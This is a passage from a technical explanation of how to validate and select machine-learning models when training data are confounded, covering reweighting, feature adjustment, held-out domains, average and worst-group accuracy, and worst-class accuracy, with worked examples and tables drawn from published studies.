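So the 200 photographs have an effective sample size of about 16. Matching would leave eight, so weighting is about twice as efficient. When the groups are symmetric, as they are here, $n_{\text{eff}}=4s(1-s)n$, where $s$ is the share of aligned examples, so the effective size cannot exceed four times the number of conflicting examples. An effective size of 200 would take about 2,550 photographs with the same share of aligned examples. The follicle images are much less confounded, so a random fifth of them, about 301 images, would have an effective size of about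 186.

Weighting would lower the validation accuracy of Delzer and Bender's coloured-squares model from 97.5% to 49.7%, close to its 51.1% on the balanced test set. It would lower the accuracy of their tissue model from 99.0% to 75%, still well above its test accuracy of 55.3%. Weighting corrects most of the overstatement in both cases, but the effective size is so small that each conflicting image counts for 12.5 percentage points, and one or two lucky predictions can change the weighted accuracy a lot.

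Whether this is good enough depends on how different the candidates are. If the hypothetical shortcut and sound models err independently, weighted accuracy on the 200 photographs picks the wrong one about once in a thousand times. But suppose two models do equally well on aligned photographs, while one is right on 92% of conflicting photographs and the other on 80%. The better model would then score higher on the four conflicting photographs only 47% of the time, and the two would tie 40% of the time.

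If the developer expects the association to persist in a weaker form, the weights can target that weaker association instead of independence, with the expected share of each group as the numerator. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, give the example of a disease known to be twice as common in men as in women, where the collected data exaggerate the difference. They resample the data to match the known proportions.

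A milder target makes the weights less extreme. If the developer expects 90% of bird photographs to be aligned in use, the effective sample size rises from 16 to about 151. But the invented models' accuracies would then differ by only 1.5 points, so even with the more precise estimates, the developer would pick the wrong model about a quarter of the time.

Rao and colleagues discuss a case where no correction is needed. Suppose a model predicts the severity of depression from brain scans, and some patients take a drug that changes the brain. If the drug relieves depression, the association between drug and severity should also exist among future patients, and removing it could make the predictions worse. If the drug has no effect on depression, there is no reason to expect the association to persist.

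### Removing the confounder's effect from the features

Matching and weighting leave the inputs unchanged. Another approach is to estimate how the confounder changes each feature and subtract that effect. Chaibub Neto and colleagues show that adjusting only the training data, as developers often do, isn't enough. A model trained on clean features can still make predictions that depend on the confounder, because the confounder still affects the features of new examples.

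They assume that the label and the confounder both affect the features, as when a disease and a patient's age both affect how the patient walks. For a single feature $X$, label $Y$ and confounder $C$, all centred at zero, the model is

$$X=\beta_Y Y+\beta_C C+U,$$

where $U$ is noise. The adjusted feature is $X-\beta_C C$, with $\beta_C$ estimated on the training data. A linear model predicts $Y$ as $bX$, and its mean squared error on held-out data is

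$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)-2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

If the held-out feature is not adjusted, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\beta_Y\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\beta_C\mathrm{Cov}(C,Y)$. The error therefore depends on the association between the confounder and label in the held-out data, even if $b$ comes from perfectly adjusted training data. Adjustment removes the last term, and $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ no longer depends on that association either.

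For example, suppose $\beta_Y$, $\beta_C$ and all the variances are 1. Training on adjusted data then gives $b=0.5$, and always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Correlation of confounder and label in held-out data | Error with raw held-out feature | Error with adjusted held-out feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 1.15 | 0.50 |

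A developer who validates on raw, confounded data would see an error of 0.35 and expect the model to do well anywhere. But when the association is reversed, the same model does worse than predicting the average.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tested this on smartphone movement data from people with and without Parkinson's disease, where age is the confounder. Over 100 random splits, they trained on 2,933 examples, then tested on 901 with the same association between age and disease and on 900 with the association reversed. Performance dropped least between the two test sets when they adjusted both the training and the test features. Matching, weighting or adjusting only the training data led to larger drops. The uncorrected model performed best when the association stayed the same but dropped most when it was reversed, so selecting a model on unshifted data would have favoured the least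 stable one.

Adjusting new examples in this way requires their confounder values. A clinic usually records a patient's age, but a bird-recognition app may have no label for a photo's background. ONION, the method Liu, Kannan and colleagues (2018) present in *Bridging the Generalization Gap*, doesn't need these values for new examples. It uses the training data to find the direction in feature space that varies most strongly with the confounder, then removes that direction from every example.

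They applied it to cell-free DNA from 520 cancer patients and 214 healthy people. They selected training data in which the cancer patients were mostly women and the healthy people mostly men. They then scored logistic regression models on a more balanced test set and on a subset of it that was as confounded as the training data.

| Model | AUC on confounded part | AUC on entire test set |
|---|---|---|
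| No correction | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Confounder direction removed | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Sex chromosomes left out | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Someone choosing by the confounded part would take the uncorrected model, which is by far the worst on the entire test set. A model that ignored sex should do about equally well on both sets, as the one without sex chromosomes nearly does. The corrected model's drop from 0.91 to 0.68 suggests that the correction overshot, so that being female now counted as slight evidence against cancer.

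The adjustment can easily overshoot. In the numerical example, a developer might estimate the confounder's effect by regressing $X$ on $C$ alone, without $Y$. With a correlation of 0.8, the estimated slope would be 1.8 instead of 1, because it would include part of the effect of $Y$. The "adjusted" feature would be $Y-0.8C+U$, which still contains the confounder but with the opposite sign. Rao and colleagues found that their adjustment moved the prediction errors in the opposite direction to the bias in the training data, possibly because they fitted it without the label.

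Chyzhyk and colleagues saw other failures:

- In simulated data where the features did carry information about the label, adjusting the training and test data together removed all of it. Fitting the adjustment on both sets also breaks the separation between them.
- When they fitted the adjustment on the training data only, the UK Biobank age model's error rose to 8.23, against 7.12 for shuffled labels. The adjustment had removed signal that motion and age share, so the model did worse than chance. Confound-isolating cross-validation showed that there was useful signal beyond motion.
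- Adjusting the income data for education lowered the error slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77. They suspect that a misspecified adjustment can add information about the confounder to the features.

Adjustment can also create an association that didn't exist. If people enter hospital because they have disease A or disease B, patients without A are more likely to have B, so A seems to protect against B. Adjusting for a variable that both the features and the label influence has the same effect, which statisticians call collider bias. An adjusted validation score is therefore reliable only if the adjustment is sound. A balanced or weighted validation set can serve as a check because it needs no model of how the confounder affects the features.

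### Holding out whole sources

If the confounder is the source of the data, such as the hospital, Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend putting all the data from each source in either the training set or the test set. Learning that most images from one hospital show pneumonia doesn't help a model if all the test images come from another. A similar split reduced the institution-only classifier in the colorectal cancer study to chance performance.

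Holding out sources can also help with confounders that nobody recorded, as long as they vary between sources. Researchers in domain generalisation train models on several sources, which they call domains, for use on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a training method in this field is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. They compare three rules:

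- **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts, and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains one model for each training domain, leaving that domain out, and scores the model on it. The developer picks the hyperparameters with the highest average score and retrains on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains.
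- **Test-domain validation** chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. A developer normally has no such data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

They applied each rule to nine training methods on seven datasets, with 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and test domain. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. To limit the oracle's advantage, they applied it only to the final checkpoint for each setting.

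One of the datasets was Colored MNIST, which has three parts. In two of them, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape, and in the third the association between colour and label is reversed. Each part served as the test domain in turn. The table gives average accuracy for empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

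| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training (ERM) by almost 12 points when both are tuned on data from the test domain, but has no advantage when both are tuned on data from the training domains. Someone who tuned IRM on test-domain data and ERM on training-domain data would report a gain of 18 points, most of it due to the selection rule.

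The design of the dataset largely explains these figures. This explanation assumes that colours are swapped in 20%, 10% and 90% of the images in the three parts, as in the original version. When the 90% part is one of the training domains, colour is nearly useless in the pooled data, and a network does best by learning shapes. When the 90% part is the test domain, the network learns colour and is right 10% of the time. Two results of about 73%, which is what a network scored on greyscale digits, and one of 10% average 52%.

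Leave-one-domain-out does worse, probably because there are only two training domains. Each network then trains on a single domain, where colour predicts better than shape. When one of the two domains is reversed, a network that learned colour from either is right only 10% to 20% of the time on the other. A network that learned nothing is right 50% of the time, so the rule favours hyperparameters that lead networks to learn little. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts better than shape in both training domains, so the rule does not favour networks that use shape. Following colour on that test domain and guessing on the other two would give an average accuracy of 37%.

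On the other six datasets, the choice of rule mattered much less. ERM averaged 69.5% accuracy with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domains in these datasets differ in what the images look like but probably not in how they relate to the labels. So the good results for training-domain validation there are weak evidence of how it would do with a strong confounder. In the published version of the paper, with fourteen methods, they again found none that beat ERM by more than one point on average under equal conditions.

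Later researchers mostly sought a compromise between ignoring the test domain and selecting on it. *OoD-Bench* (2021) replaces leave-one-domain-out with a validation set that follows neither the training nor the test distribution. Leaving domains out multiplies the number of training runs, and it removes half the data when there are only two domains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also reserves one domain for selection. In its experiments with artificial confounders, the association in that domain falls between those in the training and test domains.

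A separate validation domain can select the right model even if it is quite unlike the test domain. On Colored MNIST, a perfect shape model is right 75% of the time, so it outscores a colour model in any validation domain where more than 25% of the colours are swapped. The confounder can still be associated with the label there, as long as the association is weak enough for the sound model to score higher.

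*WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, adds several rules for selecting a model. One combines validation data from the training domains with a single query of the test domain per training run. Others set aside validation data from every domain and select by the average or worst accuracy across domains, which makes sense if the model will be used on the domains it was trained on. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference in test accuracy between oracle selection and ordinary selection to measure how much information leaks from the test domain. It recommends using several test domains, since it is harder to find hyperparameters that suit all of them.

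None of these alternatives has become standard. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, still relies mainly on training-domain validation and also reports oracle results. It acknowledges that training-domain validation may not reflect performance on new domains and that oracle selection leaks information.

### Empty groups, unrecorded confounders and shared confounders

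Matching and reweighting both fail if the validation data contain no conflicting examples. The formula for the weights would divide by zero for a landbird on water, but a program that calculates weights only for the photographs it has will never produce that error. It will give every aligned photograph a weight of 0.5, so the weighted accuracy will equal the ordinary accuracy, and the effective sample size will be the full 200, which looks ideal. The developer therefore has to count the examples in each group before looking at either number.

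Groups also become empty as the number of confounders grows. Five confounders with two values each, combined with two classes, give 64 groups. A validation set of 200 images would have about three per group, even if spread evenly. Chyzhyk and colleagues suggest isolating only the most influential confounder, because estimating the joint distribution of several takes far more data.

Balancing one confounder does not balance others that nobody recorded. Rao and colleagues drew eight dementia samples balanced for sex and eight deliberately biased by sex, and later checked age, which they hadn't controlled. Age was significantly correlated with the score in five of the balanced samples and none of the biased ones. A developer who had recorded only sex would have thought the balanced samples were free of confounding.

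Holding out sources, like external validation, can't reveal a confounder that all the sources share, such as a common way of positioning patients for X-rays. Adding another hospital with the same routine would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model.

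## Selecting by accuracy within groups

If every group has at least a few validation examples, the developer can measure accuracy in each group separately and combine the results without regard to how common the groups are. Suppose there are $G$ groups and the model classifies $k_g$ of the $n_g$ validation examples in group $g$ correctly, so that its accuracy there is $A_g=k_g/n_g$. Average group accuracy (AGA) and worst-group accuracy (WGA) are then

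$$\text{AGA}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}A_g,\qquad \text{WGA}=\min_g A_g.$$

### What each metric measures

AGA estimates how accurate the model would be if all groups were equally common. With two classes and two confounder values, this is the accuracy on an unconfounded test set with balanced classes. WGA is the lowest group accuracy. A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its group accuracies, so it can't fall below WGA, whatever the group proportions are when the model is used. WGA is therefore a useful guarantee for a developer who doesn't know those proportions, as long as the images within each group stay the same. It also suits a developer who can't accept failure in any group.

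Choosing by AGA and choosing by WGA lead to different models when one candidate does slightly better on average but much worse in a single group. Delzer and Bender report such a case for the version of the tissue images in which only one class is tied to the confounder. One network, with its last layer retrained on balanced data, had a test AGA of 81.8% and a WGA of 60.5%. Another, trained with extra weight on high-loss groups, had 81.0% and 75.6%. Choosing by AGA would gain 0.8 points on average and lose 15 in the worst group. However, the same correction method came first by both metrics on six of their nine datasets.

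Average accuracy can hide a failing group even on test data where the confounder's association has changed. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested many training methods on a version of Colored MNIST whose test data reverse the link between colour and label. Two methods had almost the same average accuracy, 74.0% and 74.1%, but worst-group accuracies of 4.1% and 73.4%. The method that scored 4.1% trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second network meant to avoid that bias. The second network may have overcorrected and learned the opposite shortcut, which is usually right on this test set because nine in ten images conflict with the training association.

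### Group labels used only for selection

Many methods for training on confounded data require a group label for every training example. The best known is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed into a practical training algorithm in 2020. At each step, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, then rescales the weights to sum to one, so that groups on which the network does badly get more weight as training continues.

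Training data can't show whether this has worked. Seven of the nine uncorrected networks in Delzer and Bender were 100% accurate in every training group, but their test WGAs ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. Sagawa and colleagues combined Group DRO with strong regularisation and early stopping to keep networks from memorising the small groups. A developer needs validation data to decide how strongly to regularise and when to stop training.

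Other methods train without group labels but may still need them for model selection. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021, trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Park and colleagues list JTT among the methods that use group labels only for validation. They chose the checkpoint for every method in their comparison by WGA, including methods designed to use no group labels at all, and explain that they did this to make the comparison fair. Their results therefore show how these methods perform only for developers who have group labels for the validation set.

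Some of the supposedly label-free methods in that comparison probably used group labels in training as well. One of them, described as weighting examples by class frequency, had a WGA of 73.4% on Colored MNIST, against 30.9% for ordinary training. The two classes in that dataset are almost equally large, so class weights could hardly have made such a difference, though group weights could have.

Papers disagree about which methods need group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists JTT as using none for training or validation. The two papers also report very different results for the same methods. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with blond hair as the label and gender as the confounder.

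| Method | Waterbirds, Li and colleagues | Waterbirds, Park and colleagues | CelebA, Li and colleagues | CelebA, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 69.1% | 47.2% | 62.6% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 72.0% | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 90.4% |

The reported figures for JTT on Waterbirds differ by 15 points, which is more than the claimed improvement of many new methods over old ones. The selection rule may account for part of this difference, but the experiments probably differ in other ways too. Isolating the rule's effect would require saving the checkpoints from each training run and applying two selection rules to the same checkpoints.

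*Let Samples Speak* comes closer to avoiding group labels. Its method infers the groups from the network's internal features, and Li and colleagues report results from the last epoch (the final pass through the training data) instead of the best one. WGA was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. Performance levelled off during training, so the exact stopping point seems to matter little. But researchers still have to set the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, and they need group labels if they use WGA to do so.

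### A study with two images per conflicting group

Group labels are of limited use when the validation set has hardly any conflicting examples. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations often avoided this problem by using large or specially curated validation sets. For example, Park and colleagues used Colored MNIST validation data in which colour and label were unrelated.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made their validation sets small and confounded. Four of their five datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, both classes are split 98 to 2 between the confounder values, so each conflicting group has only two validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one group is that small. Both versions have much larger test sets. They used the fifth dataset, of follicle images, as it was.

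For each dataset they trained one network in the ordinary way, then tried to correct it with five methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equally many images from each group, which here meant only eight per group for all datasets except the follicles.
- Group DRO continues training all layers, with more weight on groups with high loss.
- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the confounder and removes it.
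- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's prediction, asks a teacher for their true class, and adds those that exposed a mistake to the training data.

For the first four methods, they chose the model with the highest validation AGA. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so they selected its models by the teacher's judgements. The table shows AGA on the test data, in percent, when the other four methods had the true group labels.

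| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling (watermark), asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
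| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. It differs from the other methods both in how it changes the training data and in how the researchers selected its models, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead comes from each difference. The other four methods might have done better with a more reliable selection metric.

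### How much two examples can tell

Suppose one model classifies 90% of the images in a conflicting group correctly and another classifies 60% correctly. If the validation set has two images from that group and the models err independently, the better model scores higher in only 55% of draws. The models tie in 38% of draws, and the worse one scores higher in 7%. With four images across both conflicting groups, the better model scores higher in 73% of draws, ties in 20% and scores lower in 6%.

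If $p_g$ is the model's true accuracy in group $g$, the standard error of AGA is

$$\text{SE}(\text{AGA})=\frac1G\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}.$$

If true accuracy is 50% in both conflicting groups, these two groups alone give AGA a standard error of 12.5 points. The table shows how slowly this error falls as the validation set grows, if each conflicting group makes up 1% of the set.

| Images per conflicting group | Validation images in total | Standard error of AGA |
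|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 12.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2.5 points |
| 313 | 31,300 | 1.0 point |

The error is largest when $p_g$ is near 50% and disappears when it is 0% or 100%. Two conflicting images are therefore often enough to reveal that a model relies entirely on the confounder, because such a model gets nearly all of them wrong. They are much less useful for ranking partly corrected models, which get some of these images right.

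WGA also tends to underestimate a model's true worst-group accuracy when some groups are small. The accuracy of a group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and WGA is the lowest group accuracy, even when it is low only by chance. A model that is right 90% of the time in all four groups would have an average validation WGA of about 74%. AGA doesn't have this bias for a single model chosen in advance.

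Choosing the best of many models biases AGA upwards. The settings that Delzer and Bender list for P-ClArC allow at least 156 combinations, before counting training epochs. Suppose each of 156 candidates classifies only 30% of conflicting images correctly. Each then has a 0.8% chance of getting all four conflicting validation images right. If their errors were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one candidate got all four right. That model could have a validation AGA of nearly 100% and a true AGA of about 65%. Real candidates resemble one another, which makes this less likely, but the search also covers many more checkpoints.

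### How validation AGA related to test AGA

For the nine uncorrected networks, validation AGA was a good estimate of test AGA. It was off by a median of 2.7 points, compared with 19.3 for ordinary validation accuracy. Delzer and Bender had selected these networks by ordinary accuracy, so they hadn't picked them for a validation AGA that was high by chance. Several were also extreme shortcut models, for which the sampling error is small.

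The symmetric tissue dataset was the exception, with a validation AGA almost 20 points above its test AGA. One conflicting group had only two validation images, and the network got both right. If it was nearly perfect on the aligned test images, its accuracy on the conflicting ones was only about 12%, which would make the probability of getting two out of two right less than 2%. The study has a dozen groups this small, so one such fluke isn't very surprising.

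After correction and a search over many settings, validation AGA consistently overestimated test AGA. Whether it still picked a good model depended on the dataset:

- On both versions of the squares, the layer at which P-ClArC worked best on validation data was also the best on test data.
- On the asymmetric blond-hair dataset, validation AGA was highest when P-ClArC removed the confounder's direction at layer 1, and test AGA when it did so at layer 6. The researchers had to go by validation AGA and so picked a worse model.
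- On the follicle images, the P-ClArC model with the highest validation AGA scored 76.6% on test data. Another, which differed only in how it estimated the confounder's direction, would have scored 81.1%.

For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender compared the 20 models with the highest validation AGA on three datasets. On the symmetric squares, validation and test AGA followed the same general trend, although the top three models tied on validation data. On the follicles, with true group labels, models with similar validation AGA differed noticeably on test data, and some did worse than the uncorrected network. The model with the highest validation AGA still did best on test data.

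The follicle validation set has more than two images per group. A tenth of the 1,507 images should include about 27 conflicting ones if the split kept the collection's proportions. Even so, the standard error of AGA would be about 5 points, enough to change the order of the leading candidates. Looking only at the top 20 models also makes AGA appear less informative than it is, because they all have high validation scores and chance accounts for more of the differences among them than it would across the entire search.

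The number of candidate models also matters. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, so a poor model was less likely to be selected by chance. Delzer and Bender think this helps explain why Group DRO's results varied less than those of RR-ClArC, which often did better.

### The cost of wrong group labels

A small group is also easily contaminated by labelling errors. Suppose 98 of 100 landbirds are photographed on land and two on water, and an automatic tool identifies the background correctly 98% of the time. The tool will correctly label about two landbirds as being on water, but it will also give that label to about two of the 98 on land. About half of the photographs labelled as landbirds on water will then really show landbirds on land, and a shortcut model gets those right.

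The same error rate does less damage when conflicting examples are more common. Park and colleagues automatically inferred the groups in a version of Colored MNIST with more than 95% agreement. About 15% of the training images are in the smaller groups, so at 95% accuracy, roughly 77% of the images assigned to those groups would belong there. If the smaller groups made up 2% of the images, only 28% would.

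Suppose a model's accuracy is $a$ on aligned images and $c$ on conflicting ones. If only a share $\pi$ of the images in a group labelled conflicting really are conflicting, the measured accuracy for that group is $\pi c+(1-\pi)a$ instead of $c$. Delzer and Bender obtained labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, and report $\pi$ for each group. On the symmetric smiling dataset, $\pi$ was 20% in one conflicting group and 58% in the other. With labels of that quality, the invented shortcut model from the bird example would have an AGA of about 81% instead of 52.5%. The sound model would stay at 92%, so the gap would shrink from about 40 points to 11, which is less than the standard error that two images per group can produce.

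SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The next table compares test AGA under the two kinds of labels.

| Dataset | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 78.6% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 85.2% | 76.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 65.9% | 64.6% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
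| Tissue, asymmetric | 81.5% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Follicles | 76.6% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

SpRAy labelled the squares almost perfectly, yet P-ClArC lost 9 points on one version and RR-ClArC gained 7 on the other. Differences this large can therefore arise without serious labelling errors.

The same labels were used for training and selection, so either step could have caused a lower score. For RR-ClArC on the smiling portraits, Delzer and Bender could trace the problem to selection. Training with the wrong labels had produced a model that would have done about as well on test data as the best one trained with true labels, but it ranked only twelfth by validation AGA when the wrong labels were used for selection.

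On the follicle images, validation AGA was no longer meaningfully related to test AGA among the top 20 RR-ClArC models when SpRAy supplied the labels. The model with the highest validation AGA scored 68.8% on test data, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network. SpRAy may have detected a different confounder, although its clusters seemed to reflect follicle size when the researchers inspected them.

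### Getting a more reliable estimate

The most direct remedy is to collect more conflicting examples for validation. A developer would need a random sample of about 5,000 photographs to get 50 of each conflicting kind, but only 100 photographs if they searched for ducks on lawns and sparrows by the sea. The photographs collected this way should vary as much as the conflicting examples the model will be used on, because 50 photographs of the same duck would provide barely more information than one.

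If an automatic tool supplied the group labels, someone should check the small groups by hand. On the symmetric smiling dataset, SpRAy assigned only 42 of the 1,000 images to the two conflicting groups. Checking those 42 would have let someone remove the 29 that didn't belong, leaving only conflicting images, but it would have missed the seven conflicting images that SpRAy had put elsewhere.

Five-fold cross-validation makes the estimate of AGA more precise without new data, because it uses every photograph for validation once. The 1,000 bird photographs in the training and validation data include ten in each conflicting group, so the standard error of AGA falls from 12.5 points to about 5.6. The developer has to divide each group evenly among the folds, because a random draw of 200 photographs leaves at least one conflicting group empty about 20% of the time, and AGA is then undefined. Cross-validation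 requires five training runs per candidate, and it evaluates the training settings instead of one finished model. Repeating it with new splits adds little, since there are still only 20 conflicting photographs.

Averaging over random seeds or neighbouring checkpoints has a similar limit. It evens out differences between training runs, but all of them are scored on the same few validation images. If the only two images of waterbirds on land happen to be unusually easy to recognise, every run's accuracy on that group will be inflated.

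Another option is to pool the two conflicting groups. In the symmetric case, this changes nothing, because the groups are equally large and AGA already weights them equally. When one group is much smaller, the pooled accuracy is more precise, but it is biased if the model does better in one group than in the other. A developer can also pull extreme estimates towards 50%, such as by adding one imaginary correct and one imaginary wrong prediction to each group. Two out of two then counts as 75% instead of 100%, and a single image changes AGA by about 6 points instead of 12.5. Pulling the estimate towards the model's overall accuracy would be a mistake because it would again favour shortcut models.

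One could also replace the count of correct predictions in each group with the average loss, which accounts for the model's confidence. Delzer and Bender tried this in preliminary comparisons and found no substantial difference from selecting by AGA.

A confidence interval for each group's accuracy shows how uncertain the estimate is. The exact 95% interval runs from 16% to 100% after two correct predictions out of two, and from 1% to 99% after one out of two. To compare two candidates, the developer can look at the conflicting images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidates are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any such image. With four such images, the two-sided p-value is 0.125 even if the same candidate is right on all of them. Getting below the usual 5% threshold takes at least six, all in favour of the same candidate.

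## Selecting when no confounder labels exist

A developer who hasn't recorded the confounder can't calculate AGA or WGA, and may not know what the confounder is. Several substitutes use only the class labels, the model's mistakes, or unlabelled data from wherever the model will be used. Some do well on standard benchmarks, but partly because those benchmarks have unusually favourable validation sets.

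### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the lowest per-class accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They confirmed that successful methods rely on group labels for model selection, but also found that selecting by worst-class accuracy was "surprisingly effective" when no group labels were available.

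A class's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in its groups. If a share $q$ of a class is conflicting, and the model's accuracy is $a$ on the aligned examples of that class and $c$ on the conflicting ones, then

$$\text{class accuracy}=(1-q)\,a+q\,c.$$

Worst-class accuracy can therefore track worst-group accuracy (WGA) if the worst group is a large share of its class. Since the accuracy $a$ on the rest of the class can't exceed 1, a class accuracy of $W$ implies that accuracy on the conflicting group is $c\ge 1-(1-W)/q$, where $q$ is that group's share of the class. If half the class is conflicting, a class accuracy of 90% implies at least 80% accuracy on the conflicting group. If only 2% is conflicting, class accuracy can reach 98% even when the model gets every conflicting example wrong.

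The bird photographs show both a failure and a success. In the usual version, 98% of each class is aligned. In a second version, landbirds appear equally often on land and water, while waterbirds still appear mostly on water. Suppose the shortcut model for this version classifies nearly every bird on land as a landbird but uses the bird's appearance when the background is water. Suppose also that it correctly classifies 100% of landbirds on land, 92% of all birds on water and 5% of waterbirds on land.

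| Confounder tied to | Model | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Validation accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Unconfounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes | Shortcut | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 52.5% |
| Both classes | Sound | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Waterbirds only | Shortcut | 96.0% | 90.3% | 93.1% | 90.3% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds only | Sound | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

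In the symmetric version, each model does equally well on both classes, so worst-class accuracy equals validation accuracy and selects the same wrong model. In the other version, the shortcut raises accuracy on landbirds and lowers it on waterbirds. Validation accuracy averages the two effects and still selects the shortcut model, while worst-class accuracy reflects only the loss and selects the sound one. However, the margin is only 1.7 points, which is less than two photographs when there are 100 validation photographs per class.

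### Results on benchmarks with and without confounded validation data

How well worst-class accuracy works on a benchmark should depend on $q$ in the validation data. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists the group sizes of several standard datasets. The last column below shows how many points the class's accuracy would fall if the model's accuracy in the group fell by 50 points.

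| Dataset | Group | Share of its class in the validation data | Effect on class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 50% | 25 points |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Toxic comments that mention no demographic identity | 42% | 21 points |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 3 points |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Pairs in which it follows, with a negation word | 2% | 1 point |

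In the Waterbirds training data, only 5% of waterbirds are on land. In the validation data, each class is split evenly between land and water, so the background doesn't predict the class, and a model that relies on it has visibly low accuracy on at least one class. CelebA's validation data, by contrast, are about as confounded as its training data.

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports test WGA for two methods that normally use group labels for selection but here used worst-class accuracy instead. The methods are JTT and automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains the last layer with weights that depend on an ordinary model's loss on each example.

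| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, worst-class accuracy | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 84.2% | 81.1% | 52.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 68.7% |

On Waterbirds, selecting without group labels lowers scores by one to three points. On CelebA, it lowers JTT's score by 29 points, leaving it only 5 points above ordinary training, which scores 47.2%. The figures with group labels probably come from earlier publications, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap. But given the group sizes, one would expect a larger drop on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

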